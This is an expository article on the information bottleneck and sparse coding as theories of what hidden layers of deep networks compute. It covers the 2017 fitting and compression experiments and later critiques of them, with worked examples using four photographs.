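# Sparse coding and the information bottleneck as accounts of what hidden layers of deep networks compute

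## What a hidden layer is, and what it means for it to keep or lose information

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a series of intermediate stages called hidden layers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, produces these stages by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings. The result comes with no description of what each stage does, so researchers can read every number in a hidden layer and still be unable to say what the layer is for. The information bottleneck and sparse coding are two theories of what hidden layers compute.

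Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, gave the information bottleneck account, in which a layer discards information about its input but keeps what predicts the output. In the sparse coding account, a layer describes its input with a few active features from a large set, which often contains more features than the layer has neurons.

A sparse code describes something using only a few of many available items. For example, a supermarket sells thousands of products, but a receipt with twelve lines completely describes one shopper's basket.

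### Layers, activations and training

The plainest design is the feedforward network, in which numbers travel one way, from input to output. The input X is a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, for example). Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and every neuron carries out the same small calculation. It multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. For a whole layer at once, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, write this in essentially the following form:

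Tₖ = σ(AₖTₖ₋₁ + bₖ), with T₀ = X

Here Aₖ holds the weights of layer k, bₖ holds its biases, and σ is the activation function. The resulting numbers Tₖ are the layer's activations. A layer is hidden if it sits between the input and the output. The *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* treats everything up to the last layer as a representation of the data and the last layer as a linear predictor on top of it. So the hidden layers have to transform the input into a form that lets a weighted sum make the prediction.

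Without an activation function, a stack of layers would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs, and depth would add no expressive power. The two activation functions that matter here are the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out at both ends, so it is called a saturating nonlinearity. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to 0, so it is flat on one side only. Dive into Deep Learning explains that ReLU largely replaced the older squashing functions in hidden layers because it is easier to train. Training relies on the function's slope, which is either 0 or 1 for ReLU but shrinks toward 0 at both ends of a squashing function.

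Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known labels Y. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. Stochastic gradient descent takes a small random batch of examples, computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves every weight a little in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step is somewhat noisy because each batch is a random sample (hence "stochastic").

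The goal of training is a low loss on new cases, not just on the training examples. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy distinguish the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples, from the population risk, which is the expected loss on new cases from the same source. The generalisation error is the expected gap between the two, which is large for a network that has memorised its examples and small for one that generalises. Why large networks generalise as well as they do is a puzzle, and the information bottleneck was appealing partly because it offered an explanation.

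### Measuring information in bits

The information a layer keeps or loses can be measured in bits, a unit Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory* introduces the idea through surprise, since an unusual event takes more information to describe than a common one. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a certain event carries none, and the identity of one card from a shuffled pack of 52 carries about 5.7.

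The entropy H(X) is the average of this over everything X might be, so it measures how uncertain one is about X before looking. The conditional entropy H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one has seen T. The difference between them is the mutual information:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits by which seeing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. It is the same in both directions, and it is zero only when the variables are independent. For a layer with activations T, the input information I(X;T) is how much the activations reveal about the input X, and the label information I(T;Y) is how much they reveal about the label Y.

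A simple example has four photographs, a, b, c and d, each equally likely to come up. Photographs a and b show cats, and c and d show dogs. The label Y is 1 for "cat", and the person who assigns it makes a mistake one time in ten. So the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 for a and b, and 0.1 for c and d.

Four equally likely photographs have an entropy of 2 bits. The label equals 1 in half of all cases, so its entropy is 1 bit. Given any one of the photographs, the remaining uncertainty about the label is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The photograph therefore gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the label. No layer can give more, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labeller's noise.

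Now suppose that a layer gives some of the photographs identical activations, so that nothing further on can tell them apart:

| Groups that the activations still distinguish | Input information (bits) | Label information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 2 | 0.53 |
| a, b, {c, d} | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 1 | 0.53 |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 1 | 0 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 0 | 0 |

Merging the two cats, a and b, and the two dogs, c and d, discards half of the input information but keeps all the label information, because a and b predict the label equally well, and so do c and d. Merging each cat with a dog discards the same amount of input information but loses all the label information. The information bottleneck is the problem of finding mergers of the first kind, which keep the least input information for a given amount of label information.

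The network in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) has the same structure on a larger scale. Its input is 12 binary digits, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns and 12 bits of entropy, but only about 0.99 bits are relevant to the yes-or-no label. The labelling rule has a symmetry that sorts the patterns into 64 groups, and the label depends only on the group, so at most six bits could replace the twelve. In real photographs, the relevant share is far smaller. Tishby and Zaslavsky start from the observation that most of the entropy of a typical input carries little information about its category.

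Any reversible change to the activations, such as rotating them, stretching them or swapping neurons, leaves both mutual information quantities unchanged. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby accordingly treat a layer as a single variable, count two layers as equivalent if a reversible map connects them, and call the interpretation of a single neuron practically meaningless. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) still present the two numbers as possible "order parameters", the physicist's term for a few quantities that sum up a large system. But rotating a sparse code may turn a description with three active neurons into one in which every neuron is active, without changing either number. These two numbers alone therefore cannot confirm or refute what sparse coding claims about a layer.

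### What a later layer cannot regain

Each layer of a feedforward network works only from the activations of the layer before, which leads to a simple and rather severe rule, the data processing inequality. For layers T₁, T₂ and so on:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …

H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

Later layers cannot regain information about the input or the label that an earlier layer has lost. The exercise solutions in Boulder Theoretical Biophysics' *Neuroscience Mini-course* (2019) prove this in a few lines. Knowing both T₁ and T₂ leaves no more uncertainty about Y than knowing T₂ alone. But T₂ is computed entirely from T₁, so knowing both leaves the same uncertainty as knowing T₁ alone. Hence H(Y|T₂) is at least as large as H(Y|T₁), and subtracting each from H(Y) gives the inequality I(Y;T₂) ≤ I(Y;T₁). In the example, once a layer has paired each cat with a dog, the label information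 is zero in that layer and every later one.

(Many current networks have shortcuts that carry earlier activations past a layer. For those, the chain holds only if one counts whatever the shortcut carries as part of the layer. And the rule binds the true values only: Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, points out that estimates of mutual information can break it, and in published experiments sometimes do.)

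Label information can only fall with depth, even though depth makes these networks good at predicting labels. Both are possible because mutual information measures how much information is present, regardless of how hard it is to use. The raw pixels contain all the information that any layer can have about whether the animal is a cat, but in a form that no weighted sum can use. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) reports that Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of several image networks and found that it separated the classes better at deeper layers.

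Spiridonov and colleagues measured something close to "keeping the input" in nine standard image networks. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder that used the layer's output to rebuild the small patches of numbers the layer reads. Their score is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, the first layer scored close to 1.0 and the last scored 0.1 to 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. In the other two, the last layer scored 0.66 and 0.79.

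Depth predicted the loss less consistently across networks than the number of directions of variation in the patches relative to the number of outputs available to carry them. Some of the loss is built into the design, because ReLU gives every negative number the same output and no decoder can undo that. Layers with random weights also lose a good deal, and training increased the loss in some architectures and reduced it in others. Spiridonov and colleagues note that their score is not Shannon information, because a restricted decoder can miss information that is present. A layer may therefore have lost fewer bits than this test indicates.

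### Three meanings of "compression"

Writers on both sides say that hidden layers compress, but they mean at least three different things by "compress." The four photographs are enough to show the differences.

One meaning is that the activations carry fewer bits about the input, which is compression in the information bottleneck's sense. Suppose a single neuron computes the weighted sums 2, 1, −1 and −2 for a, b, c and d. With ReLU, its activations are 2, 1, 0 and 0. The two dogs now have the same activation, so the information about the input has dropped from 2 bits to 1.5.

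Another is geometric compression, in which activations gather into tight clusters. If the same neuron uses a tanh instead, its activations are roughly 0.96, 0.76, −0.76 and −0.96. Multiplying its weights by four moves all of them to within 0.001 of either 1 or −1. On a plot they would look like two dots, one for cats and one for dogs. The four values still differ in the later decimal places, so the input information is still 2 bits. Anyone who rounded the activations to one decimal place before counting would report 1 bit, and the neuron would appear to have lost information. Geiger argues that much of the compression reported in the literature is compatible with this kind of clustering, or with the activations simply shrinking, and that a true fall in input information can often be ruled out. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy likewise treat the clustering of inputs with the same label as the phenomenon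 worth studying.

The remaining meaning of compression, from sparse coding, is packing many features into few dimensions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, describe this arrangement, called superposition, as using non-orthogonal directions in a space with fewer dimensions than features. For example, let two neurons represent the four photographs as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The two neurons then hold four features and keep all 2 bits of input information, and the four points lie well apart, so neither of the other meanings applies.

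But if photographs a and c are both present, their activations cancel to (0, 0), which is also the neurons' activation when there is no photograph. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, call this kind of disturbance interference and regard it as a drawback of the packing. Interference stays low as long as few features are active at once, which is why superposition depends on sparsity.

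## The information bottleneck account of what layers compute

The information bottleneck began as a method for compressing data, sixteen years before Tishby and Zaslavsky applied it to hidden layers. The method grew out of an older idea, the minimal sufficient statistic.

### From sufficient statistics to a trade-off

Suppose someone flips a biased coin a hundred times to estimate its bias. The order of the heads and tails doesn't help, so the number of heads is as useful as the full record. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient, because the rest of the data adds nothing about the unknown quantity. A sufficient summary is minimal if it can be computed from any other sufficient summary, so it contains nothing unnecessary. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, prove that the minimal sufficient statistics are exactly the representations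 that keep all the available information about the label while keeping as little as possible about the input. For the four photographs, the minimal sufficient statistic is the grouping {a, b}, {c, d}.

Exact sufficiency is sensitive to tiny changes in label probabilities, though. Suppose photograph b is slightly blurred, so that the labeller calls it a cat with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9. A sufficient statistic now has to distinguish a from b, even though merging them would reduce the input information by half a bit and the label information by only about 0.0001 bits.

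Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, replaced the all-or-nothing requirement with a trade-off. One of their examples is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, but it keeps the words. The standard theory of lossy compression, rate distortion theory, could not explain why the transcript is a good summary unless someone first specified how bad each kind of error is, and nobody knows the right specification for speech. They proposed that a second variable Y (here, the transcript) should determine what matters. The method then looks for the representation T that minimises

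L = I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

β sets how many bits of information about the input one is willing to keep for each bit of information about the label. At β = 0 the best representation maps every input to the same point, and larger values allow more detail. T must depend on X alone, but the dependence can be random, so a representation is a table of probabilities p(t|x), the chance that input x is mapped to state t.

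Early applications did not involve neural networks. In document sorting, for example, X is a word, Y is the topic of the document it came from, and T is a cluster of words. Shamir and colleagues show that when the topics are equally common, sorting with clusters that keep half of the words' information about the topic requires documents about twice as long for a similar guarantee against misclassification.

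### The three equations

Tishby and colleagues derived three equations that the best representation must satisfy:

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β)

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|t)

The last two are just averages. The share of inputs in state t, p(t), is the average of p(t|x) over all inputs. The prediction attached to state t, p(y|t), is the average of the label probabilities of the inputs in that state. *The Dual Information Bottleneck* (2020) identifies this second average as the Bayes-optimal decoder, the best possible prediction of the label from t.

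The equation for p(t|x) assigns inputs to states. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse one predicts the label of x by using the state's average label probabilities instead of x's own. It is zero when the two agree. An input therefore goes mostly to states that predict its label well, and β sets how strongly a mismatch counts against a state. The factor p(t) favours states that are already common, and Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Y was introduced so that the measure of error, D, would follow from the minimisation instead of being chosen in advance.

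Each equation depends on the solutions to the others, so one starts from a guess and updates it repeatedly. For the original four photographs, the guess can use two states, with each cat assigned to state 1 with probability 0.6 and each dog to state 2 with the same probability. State 1 then predicts "cat" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. With β = 2, one round of updates raises the cats' probability of state 1 from 0.6 to 0.63, which sharpens the state's prediction, and further rounds raise it to about 0.95. With β = 1.5, the first round lowers the probability to just under 0.6, and further rounds lower it to 0.5, where the two states are interchangeable and the representation is in effect a single point.

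Tishby and colleagues proved that this procedure converges, but not that it finds the best answer. If the starting guess is exactly 0.5, the guess stays at 0.5 for every β, even where a better representation exists. More generally, any optimal representation must satisfy the equations, but *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) notes that some of their solutions are suboptimal.

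### The information curve and its phase transitions

Plotting the most label information that any representation can have for each amount of input information gives the information curve. It lies in the information plane, with input information on the horizontal axis and label information on the vertical one. No representation lies above the curve. It rises and bends over (it is concave), and where it is smooth its slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β. For the four photographs, some solutions are:

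| β | Probability that a cat goes to state 1 | Input information (bits) | Label information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

The solution stays a single point until β passes 1/0.64, or about 1.56. Then the point splits in two, with cats leaning towards one state and dogs towards the other. This is called a phase transition, by analogy with freezing water, because a small change in β changes the kind of solution. The information rises smoothly from zero after the split. There is no further split, however large β becomes, because telling the two cats or the two dogs apart adds no relevant information.

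The threshold comes from the slope of the curve at the origin, which is 0.64 here. Below β = 1/0.64, even the cheapest bit of label information costs more than it is worth. (Tishby and colleagues wrote that the curves leave the origin with infinite slope. That cannot be right, since a representation never has more label information than input information, which limits the slope to 1.)

*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the β at which this first transition happens. For two equally common classes whose labels are wrong with probability ε, the formula gives 1/(1 − 2ε)². In general it gives only an upper limit on the threshold, but it is exact for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wu and colleagues also trained networks on an approximate version of the objective. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels corrupted,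 they predicted a threshold of 1.0483 and observed 1.048. The match was looser for handwritten zeros and ones with 20% of the labels flipped, where the formula gives about 2.8 but the networks stayed at chance until β reached 3.25. They also found that a network too small for its task needs a higher β, because its limitations act like extra label noise.

Problems with more structure can have several transitions. If the label included the breed as well as the species, cats would probably separate from dogs first, and the breeds would separate at higher values of β. Tishby and colleagues describe these transitions as a hierarchy in which each split (or bifurcation) adds detail.

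### Layers as points near the curve

Tishby and Zaslavsky treated each hidden layer as a bottleneck in its own right. Because each layer works only from the one before (an arrangement called a Markov chain), one can score layer k by what it does with the layer below it:

I(Tₖ₋₁;Tₖ) + β I(Y;Tₖ₋₁|Tₖ)

The left-hand term is the number of bits the layer keeps from the layer below. The right-hand term is β times the label information the layer loses from the layer below. Lower scores are better, and the curve sets the limit for the whole network. Each hidden layer gets its own score, whereas an ordinary loss function applies only to the output.

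In their account, going deeper into a network is like lowering β, with each layer keeping a coarser description than the one before.

They also conjectured that the layers should sit just after the bifurcations. Their argument starts with a single neuron, which by Bayes' theorem can compute the probability of a class from a weighted sum of its inputs if those inputs are independent of one another within each class. When correlations between the inputs matter, a weighted sum is not enough, and the network needs another layer to re-describe the data. They argue that the same correlations determine the values of β at which the optimal representation splits. The data alone would then determine how many layers a problem needs, and bifurcations that do not depend on each other would share a layer.

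The 2015 paper only sketches this idea. Its path of layers in the information plane is hypothetical, and measurements came two years later, with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's training experiments. Tishby and Zaslavsky did not expect existing training methods to reach the best point on the curve, but they hoped the theory would lead to better methods.

They also noted that getting close to the curve requires randomness, which ordinary layers lack. In the photograph example, the solutions in the table below one bit send each cat to state 1 only some of the time. A layer without randomness can keep more than 0 bits but less than 1 only by separating one photograph from the other three. It then keeps 0.81 bits of input information and 0.17 bits of label information, while the curve allows 0.46 bits of label information.

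### Does compression reduce the number of examples needed?

The curve depends on the true probabilities of inputs and labels, but a network sees only n training examples. Tishby and Zaslavsky used this gap to argue that layers ought to compress. They took bounds from Shamir and colleagues, which they wrote as

I(T;Y) ≤ Î(T;Y) + O(K|𝒴|/√n)

I(X;T) ≤ Î(X;T) + O(K/√n)

Here Î is the value calculated from the training examples, K is the number of states the representation can take, |𝒴| is the number of possible labels, and O(…) means "at most a constant times". So the possible error doubles when K doubles, and halves when n is four times as large. It does not depend on the number of possible inputs. When there are few states, many examples fall in each one, so its label probabilities are easy to estimate. The raw input has far too many states for that, and Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that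 "compression is thus necessary for generalization."

Tishby and Zaslavsky connected the number of states, K, to information in bits by replacing K with 2^I(X;T), the "effective" number of states. If this substitution is right, dropping one bit of input information halves the error, so a network could reach the same accuracy with a quarter of the examples.

This step is a heuristic, which they did not prove. It borrows from the theory of coding long sequences, where all but about 2^H of the possible sequences (H is the entropy) can be ignored because they almost never occur. But a classifier handles inputs one at a time, and its errors on rare inputs count. In *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) construct a case with an entropy of one bit, which should mean two effective states under the heuristic. One input occurs 99% of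 the time, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over more than 2⁹⁰ others. If the labels follow no pattern, getting the error below half a percent requires seeing about half of those rare inputs, which is more than any dataset could contain.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues proved a weaker version. If the representation is fixed before the training data is seen and has entropy H (which equals the input information when the layer has no randomness), then about 2^(6H/ε)/ε² examples are enough to keep the gap between training error and true error below ε, apart from a term for the desired confidence. Fewer bits reduce this number exponentially, as Tishby and Zaslavsky supposed. But H is divided by ε, so for ε = 0.01 each bit adds 600 to the exponent. The case that Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed shows that no proof can remove this dependence on ε entirely.

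Requiring the representation to be fixed in advance is a bigger problem, because networks learn their layers from the same examples. An encoder could memorise the training set and map each example to its label. With two equally common classes, it would keep one bit of information about the input, and that bit would predict the training labels perfectly. This representation is ideal by the bottleneck's standard, but it may be useless on new inputs. A small number of bits therefore cannot guarantee generalisation when the encoder learns from the labels.

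Shamir and colleagues' own theorems have the same difficulty. Their bound without the number of possible inputs applies only to a representation chosen beforehand. When the sample also determines the representation, their simplified bound grows with the square root of that number. They prove another bound that contains I(X;T) directly and holds for learned representations, but it still includes the number of states, and its constants depend on the distribution of inputs. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues point out that these constants are so large for rare inputs that the guarantee takes effect only after the training set has covered nearly every possible input. The 2015 argument therefore gives a reason to expect that compression could help, but does not prove that it does. Later work, such as *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), derives new bounds that scale with the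 degree of bottleneck.

### When the label has no noise

Much of the account above changes if the labeller of the photographs never makes a mistake, because Y is then a function of X. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the information curve then becomes two straight segments. It rises with slope 1 until the representation has all the label information (one bit, for the photographs), and is flat after that.

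A straight segment has a single slope, so increasing β does not move the best representation gradually from coarse to fine. For β below 1, the best representation is at the origin, and for every finite β above 1, it is at the corner where the segments meet. When β is exactly 1, all the points on the rising segment are equally good.

This is the usual situation in classification. Even if the labels are noisy in principle, each input has only one label in a training set where no input repeats. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the problem also holds approximately when the labels are nearly noise-free.

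They draw two further consequences. The first is that an optimal representation can be uninteresting. For example, a representation could output the correct label some of the time and 0 otherwise. All its information about the input is also information about the label, so it lies on the curve, but it compresses by discarding information at random. The objective does not require an optimal compression of photographs to merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging either with teapots, though one might have hoped it would.

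The other consequence concerns the 2015 account. If a network classifies every training example correctly, its last hidden layer has all the label information, and by the data processing inequality so does every earlier layer. All the layers then lie on the flat segment or at its corner. Deeper layers may still discard more of the input, but they cannot lose any label information, so a falling β cannot describe increasing depth.

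Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy two-neuron bottleneck. Varying β produced only three kinds of solution: almost no compression, one tight cluster per digit, or everything in one cluster. The collapse to one cluster happened at a β of about 2.2 instead of the predicted 1. They attributed the difference to practical details of the optimisation.

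They fix this by squaring the compression term and maximising I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T)², where λ sets the weight of the compression penalty. Each additional bit then adds a larger penalty than the last, so the optimum can lie partway up a straight segment. With perfectly labelled photographs, λ = 1 gives half a bit and λ = 0.5 gives the full bit. On MNIST, raising λ reduced the number of clusters from ten to six, then three, then one. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that any increasing, strictly convex function of I(X;T) can be used in place of the square to recover the rising part of the curve. They also give the exact λ for each level of compression when the shape of the curve is known, as it is for noise-free labels, so a single optimisation can replace a search over many values.

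These remedies make the whole rising segment reachable, but the compressions found there are not necessarily meaningful. In one MNIST run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that finding useful compressions generally requires a measure of quality in addition to the two mutual informations.

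## The 2017 experiment that reported a fitting phase and a compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how layers in real networks move through the information plane by measuring each layer's information about the input and the label throughout training. They used a task small enough to list every possible input and networks small enough to train many times.

### The task and the measurement

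The 12 binary digits of each input stand for 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, each of them on or off. A function f(x) turns the pattern into a single number that stays the same when the sphere rotates, which is why the 4,096 patterns fall into only 64 groups. The label follows a softened threshold rule:

p(Y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(f(x) − θ)))

A pattern with f(x) far above the threshold θ almost always gets the label 1, and one far below it almost always gets 0. The label is uncertain when f(x) is close to θ. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose θ to make the two labels about equally common, and made the steepness γ high enough for the input to carry about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

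They softened the rule because mutual information doesn't distinguish a simple rule from a complicated one when every pattern has a definite label. Shuffling the patterns at random would remove any geometric structure from the labels but leave I(X;Y) unchanged. With a soft rule, the label probabilities also depend on each pattern's distance from the boundary.

The main network had tanh hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, according to Geiger, though the 2017 paper gives slightly different widths in different places. Training used stochastic gradient descent, with no penalty to keep the weights small or the activations sparse.

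To get finite information values that could change during training, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used binning. They divided each neuron's output range, −1 to 1, into 30 equal intervals, each about 0.067 wide. Two input patterns counted as indistinguishable in a layer if each neuron's output fell in the same interval for both. A layer of three neurons has 30³, or 27,000, possible combinations of intervals, and one can compute both kinds of information by counting how many of the 4,096 patterns fall into each. The main objection to the experiment became that the network itself does no such rounding, so these counts may be a poor measure of the information in it.

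Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby repeated the training from 50 random sets of starting weights, each time with a new random sample of patterns. The samples contained 5, 45 or 85 per cent of the 4,096 patterns (roughly 205, 1,840 or 3,480 examples). They computed the information values over all the patterns with the true label probabilities, so the label information also reflects performance on patterns outside the training sample.

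### Two phases, and what happens with little data

With random starting weights, the first layers keep nearly all the information about the input, but information about the label drops sharply from layer to layer. During the fitting phase, which lasts a few hundred epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training examples), label information rises in the deeper layers. Input information then falls slowly, bending the layers' paths to the left in the information plane. This compression phase takes up most of the training, which ran to about 10,000 epochs.

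The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended at nearby points, so Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged them. The rise in label information was no surprise, since the loss function rewards it. Nothing in the loss rewards a fall in input information, and they called the observation and explanation of this phase their main result. They also ruled out one simple explanation, that the weights were shrinking towards zero. The weights in fact grew a good deal during training. (As with the four photographs, larger weights alone can make a tanh layer seem to lose information once its activations are rounded.)

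The fitting phase looked much the same whether the network was trained on 5 per cent of the patterns or 85. With 85 per cent, label information mostly kept rising while the layers compressed. With 5 per cent, compression removed a large part of the label information that the layers had just gained. The smaller sample has only about three training examples for each symmetry group, and a layer can merge patterns with different labels without increasing the training error if the sample does not contain those patterns. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described this as overfitting and blamed it largely on the compression phase, so even in the original experiment compression did not always help generalisation. They noted that stopping the training early would avoid the problem.

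Further runs varied the training sample from 3 to 85 per cent of the data, and each layer's end points lay along a smooth line. The end points of the first layers hardly changed, because even random weights preserve most of the information there. With more examples, deeper layers ended with more information about the label, and the middle layers also kept more information about the input, since a larger sample makes more details of the input relevant.

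### How close the layers came to the curve

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used the information bottleneck equations for a more demanding test. For each trained layer, they put the label probabilities for its binned states, p(y|t), into the equation for p(t|x), which gives the best assignment of inputs to states for any chosen β. They then looked for the β at which this best assignment differed least from the layer's actual one.

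Five layers lay very close to the theoretical curve. The best-fitting β decreased with depth, as the 2015 account predicted, and the slope of the curve at each layer's position matched 1/β. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the layers satisfy the bottleneck equations to within numerical precision.

However, closeness to the curve is weaker evidence than it seems, because this task has so little label noise. A representation that records only the more likely label for each pattern keeps one bit of input information and must keep at least 0.95 of the 0.99 available bits of label information. The curve is therefore almost flat from one bit to twelve. Any layer that preserves nearly all the label information will lie just below it, even if the layer has discarded no input information. The match between the slopes is stronger evidence, but the slopes of a nearly flat curve are small and hard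 to tell apart.

### The drift and diffusion explanation

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked for the cause of compression in the gradients, the slopes that determine which way training moves each weight. For every layer, they compared the size of the average gradient with how much the gradient varied from batch to batch.

Early in training the average is much larger than the fluctuations, so nearly every batch moves a given weight in the same direction. They called this the drift phase. At around epoch 350 the ratio reverses. The network now gets most training examples right, the average gradient is small, and what remains is mostly the accident of which examples are in the batch. They called this the diffusion phase, after the random spreading of particles in a liquid. The change came at about the same epoch as the bend in the information plane, and they argued that diffusion causes compression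 as follows:

1. Once the gradients are mostly noise, each weight takes a random walk. The walk isn't entirely free, because a step that raises the training error produces a gradient that pushes the weights back.
2. A Fokker–Planck equation describes how the probabilities of a random walker's positions spread out over time. Here, they argued, the spread ends in the distribution of weights with the highest entropy that the training error allows.
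3. This also maximises H(X|T), the remaining uncertainty about the input.
4. Since H(X) stays at 12 bits, the input information must fall.

The third step is the weak one. The entropy of the weights is uncertainty about which network training will produce, and it can be large even when H(X|T), the uncertainty about which input a particular network has received, is zero. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that the paper does not rigorously derive the link. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) calls matching the two pairs of phases "rather bold", and adds that the argument does not rigorously explain how the noise can leave generalisation intact.

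Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), contains two later attempts to strengthen the case, one of them experimental. In a revised version of the study, as the batch size varied, the start of compression and the change in the gradients shifted together, roughly linearly. This would be expected if diffusion caused compression, but also if both began when the training error became small.

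The other was a derivation from 2019 work with Amichai Painsky. It splits a layer's weights into their values w* at the end of the drift phase and their random displacement δw since then. The next layer receives the sum of w*·T and δw·T. In very wide layers, and under some conditions on the weights and activations, these behave like independent Gaussian variables. In the derivation, the first is signal and the second is noise. The noise grows as the random walk continues, mostly in directions that do not affect the loss, so less and less of the irrelevant information reaches the next layer.

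But δw·T is noise only to someone who does not know δw. When a trained network processes an input, its weights are fixed, so the previous layer determines δw·T as exactly as it determines w*·T. Shwartz-Ziv accepts that a network with fixed weights is in principle a deterministic map, and points to finite numerical precision and saturating neurons as ways in which it can still lose information. Those would be the actual causes of any loss, and diffusion would at most move the weights to where they take effect. An experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) also counts against the account. It reproduced the compression with gradients computed from all the training examples at once, which removes the batch noise.

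The explanation also left open why different layers stop compressing at different points. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby hypothesized that layers stall near the phase transitions of the information curve, because physical systems settle very slowly near such transitions. This would fit the 2015 conjecture that layers lie just after the bifurcations.

### Why depth might speed up compression

If diffusion causes the compression, it might also explain why deep networks are useful. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained six designs, with one to six hidden layers, on 80 per cent of the patterns, again 50 times each. The first hidden layer had 12 neurons and each further layer had two fewer. The network with one hidden layer still did not have a high level of information about the labels after 10,000 epochs. With six hidden layers, the output had all the relevant information within 400 epochs. Networks with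 five or six hidden layers reached their end points in about half the epochs that networks with four needed. The layers nearest the output compressed before the earlier ones.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby explain why extra layers speed up compression by pointing to how slowly diffusion adds entropy. The width of a diffusing cloud grows with the square root of time, so doubling the width takes four times as long. Each doubling adds only one bit of entropy per dimension. Entropy therefore grows with the logarithm of time, and the time needed to compress grows exponentially with the amount of compression. This makes several small compressions much quicker than one large one, provided that each layer starts from the compressed output of the layer before.

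Suppose that compressing by an amount s takes exp(s) steps, and that the total compression needed is 6:

| Division of the work | Steps |
|---|---|
| One stage of 6 | 403 |
| Two stages of 3 | 40 |
| Three stages of 2 | 22 |
| Six stages of 1 | 16 |
| Twelve stages of 0.5 | 20 |

Most of the saving comes from the first few divisions, and by twelve stages the total is rising again. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe the saving as exponential in the number of layers, which holds if each added layer contributes the same amount of compression, so that total compression grows with depth. If total compression is fixed, the saving levels off.

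The 2019 work replaced the exponential with a power law, under which K hidden layers should make training faster by a factor of K^(1/α). The exponent α measures how fast the weights spread out. For ordinary diffusion it is at most 0.5, so the speed-up should be at least K². The revised experiment timed networks with one to five layers until they reached 98 per cent accuracy, and gave α = 0.55. At that value, five layers train about 19 times as fast as one, which is less than the predicted minimum of 25.

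The fit supports the power law better than the derivation does. As printed in the thesis, the formula for the time needed to compress by a given amount gives a shorter time for a larger amount. The printed inequality meant to show the benefit of depth puts the single-layer time below the total for many layers, which is the opposite of the conclusion the thesis draws from it.

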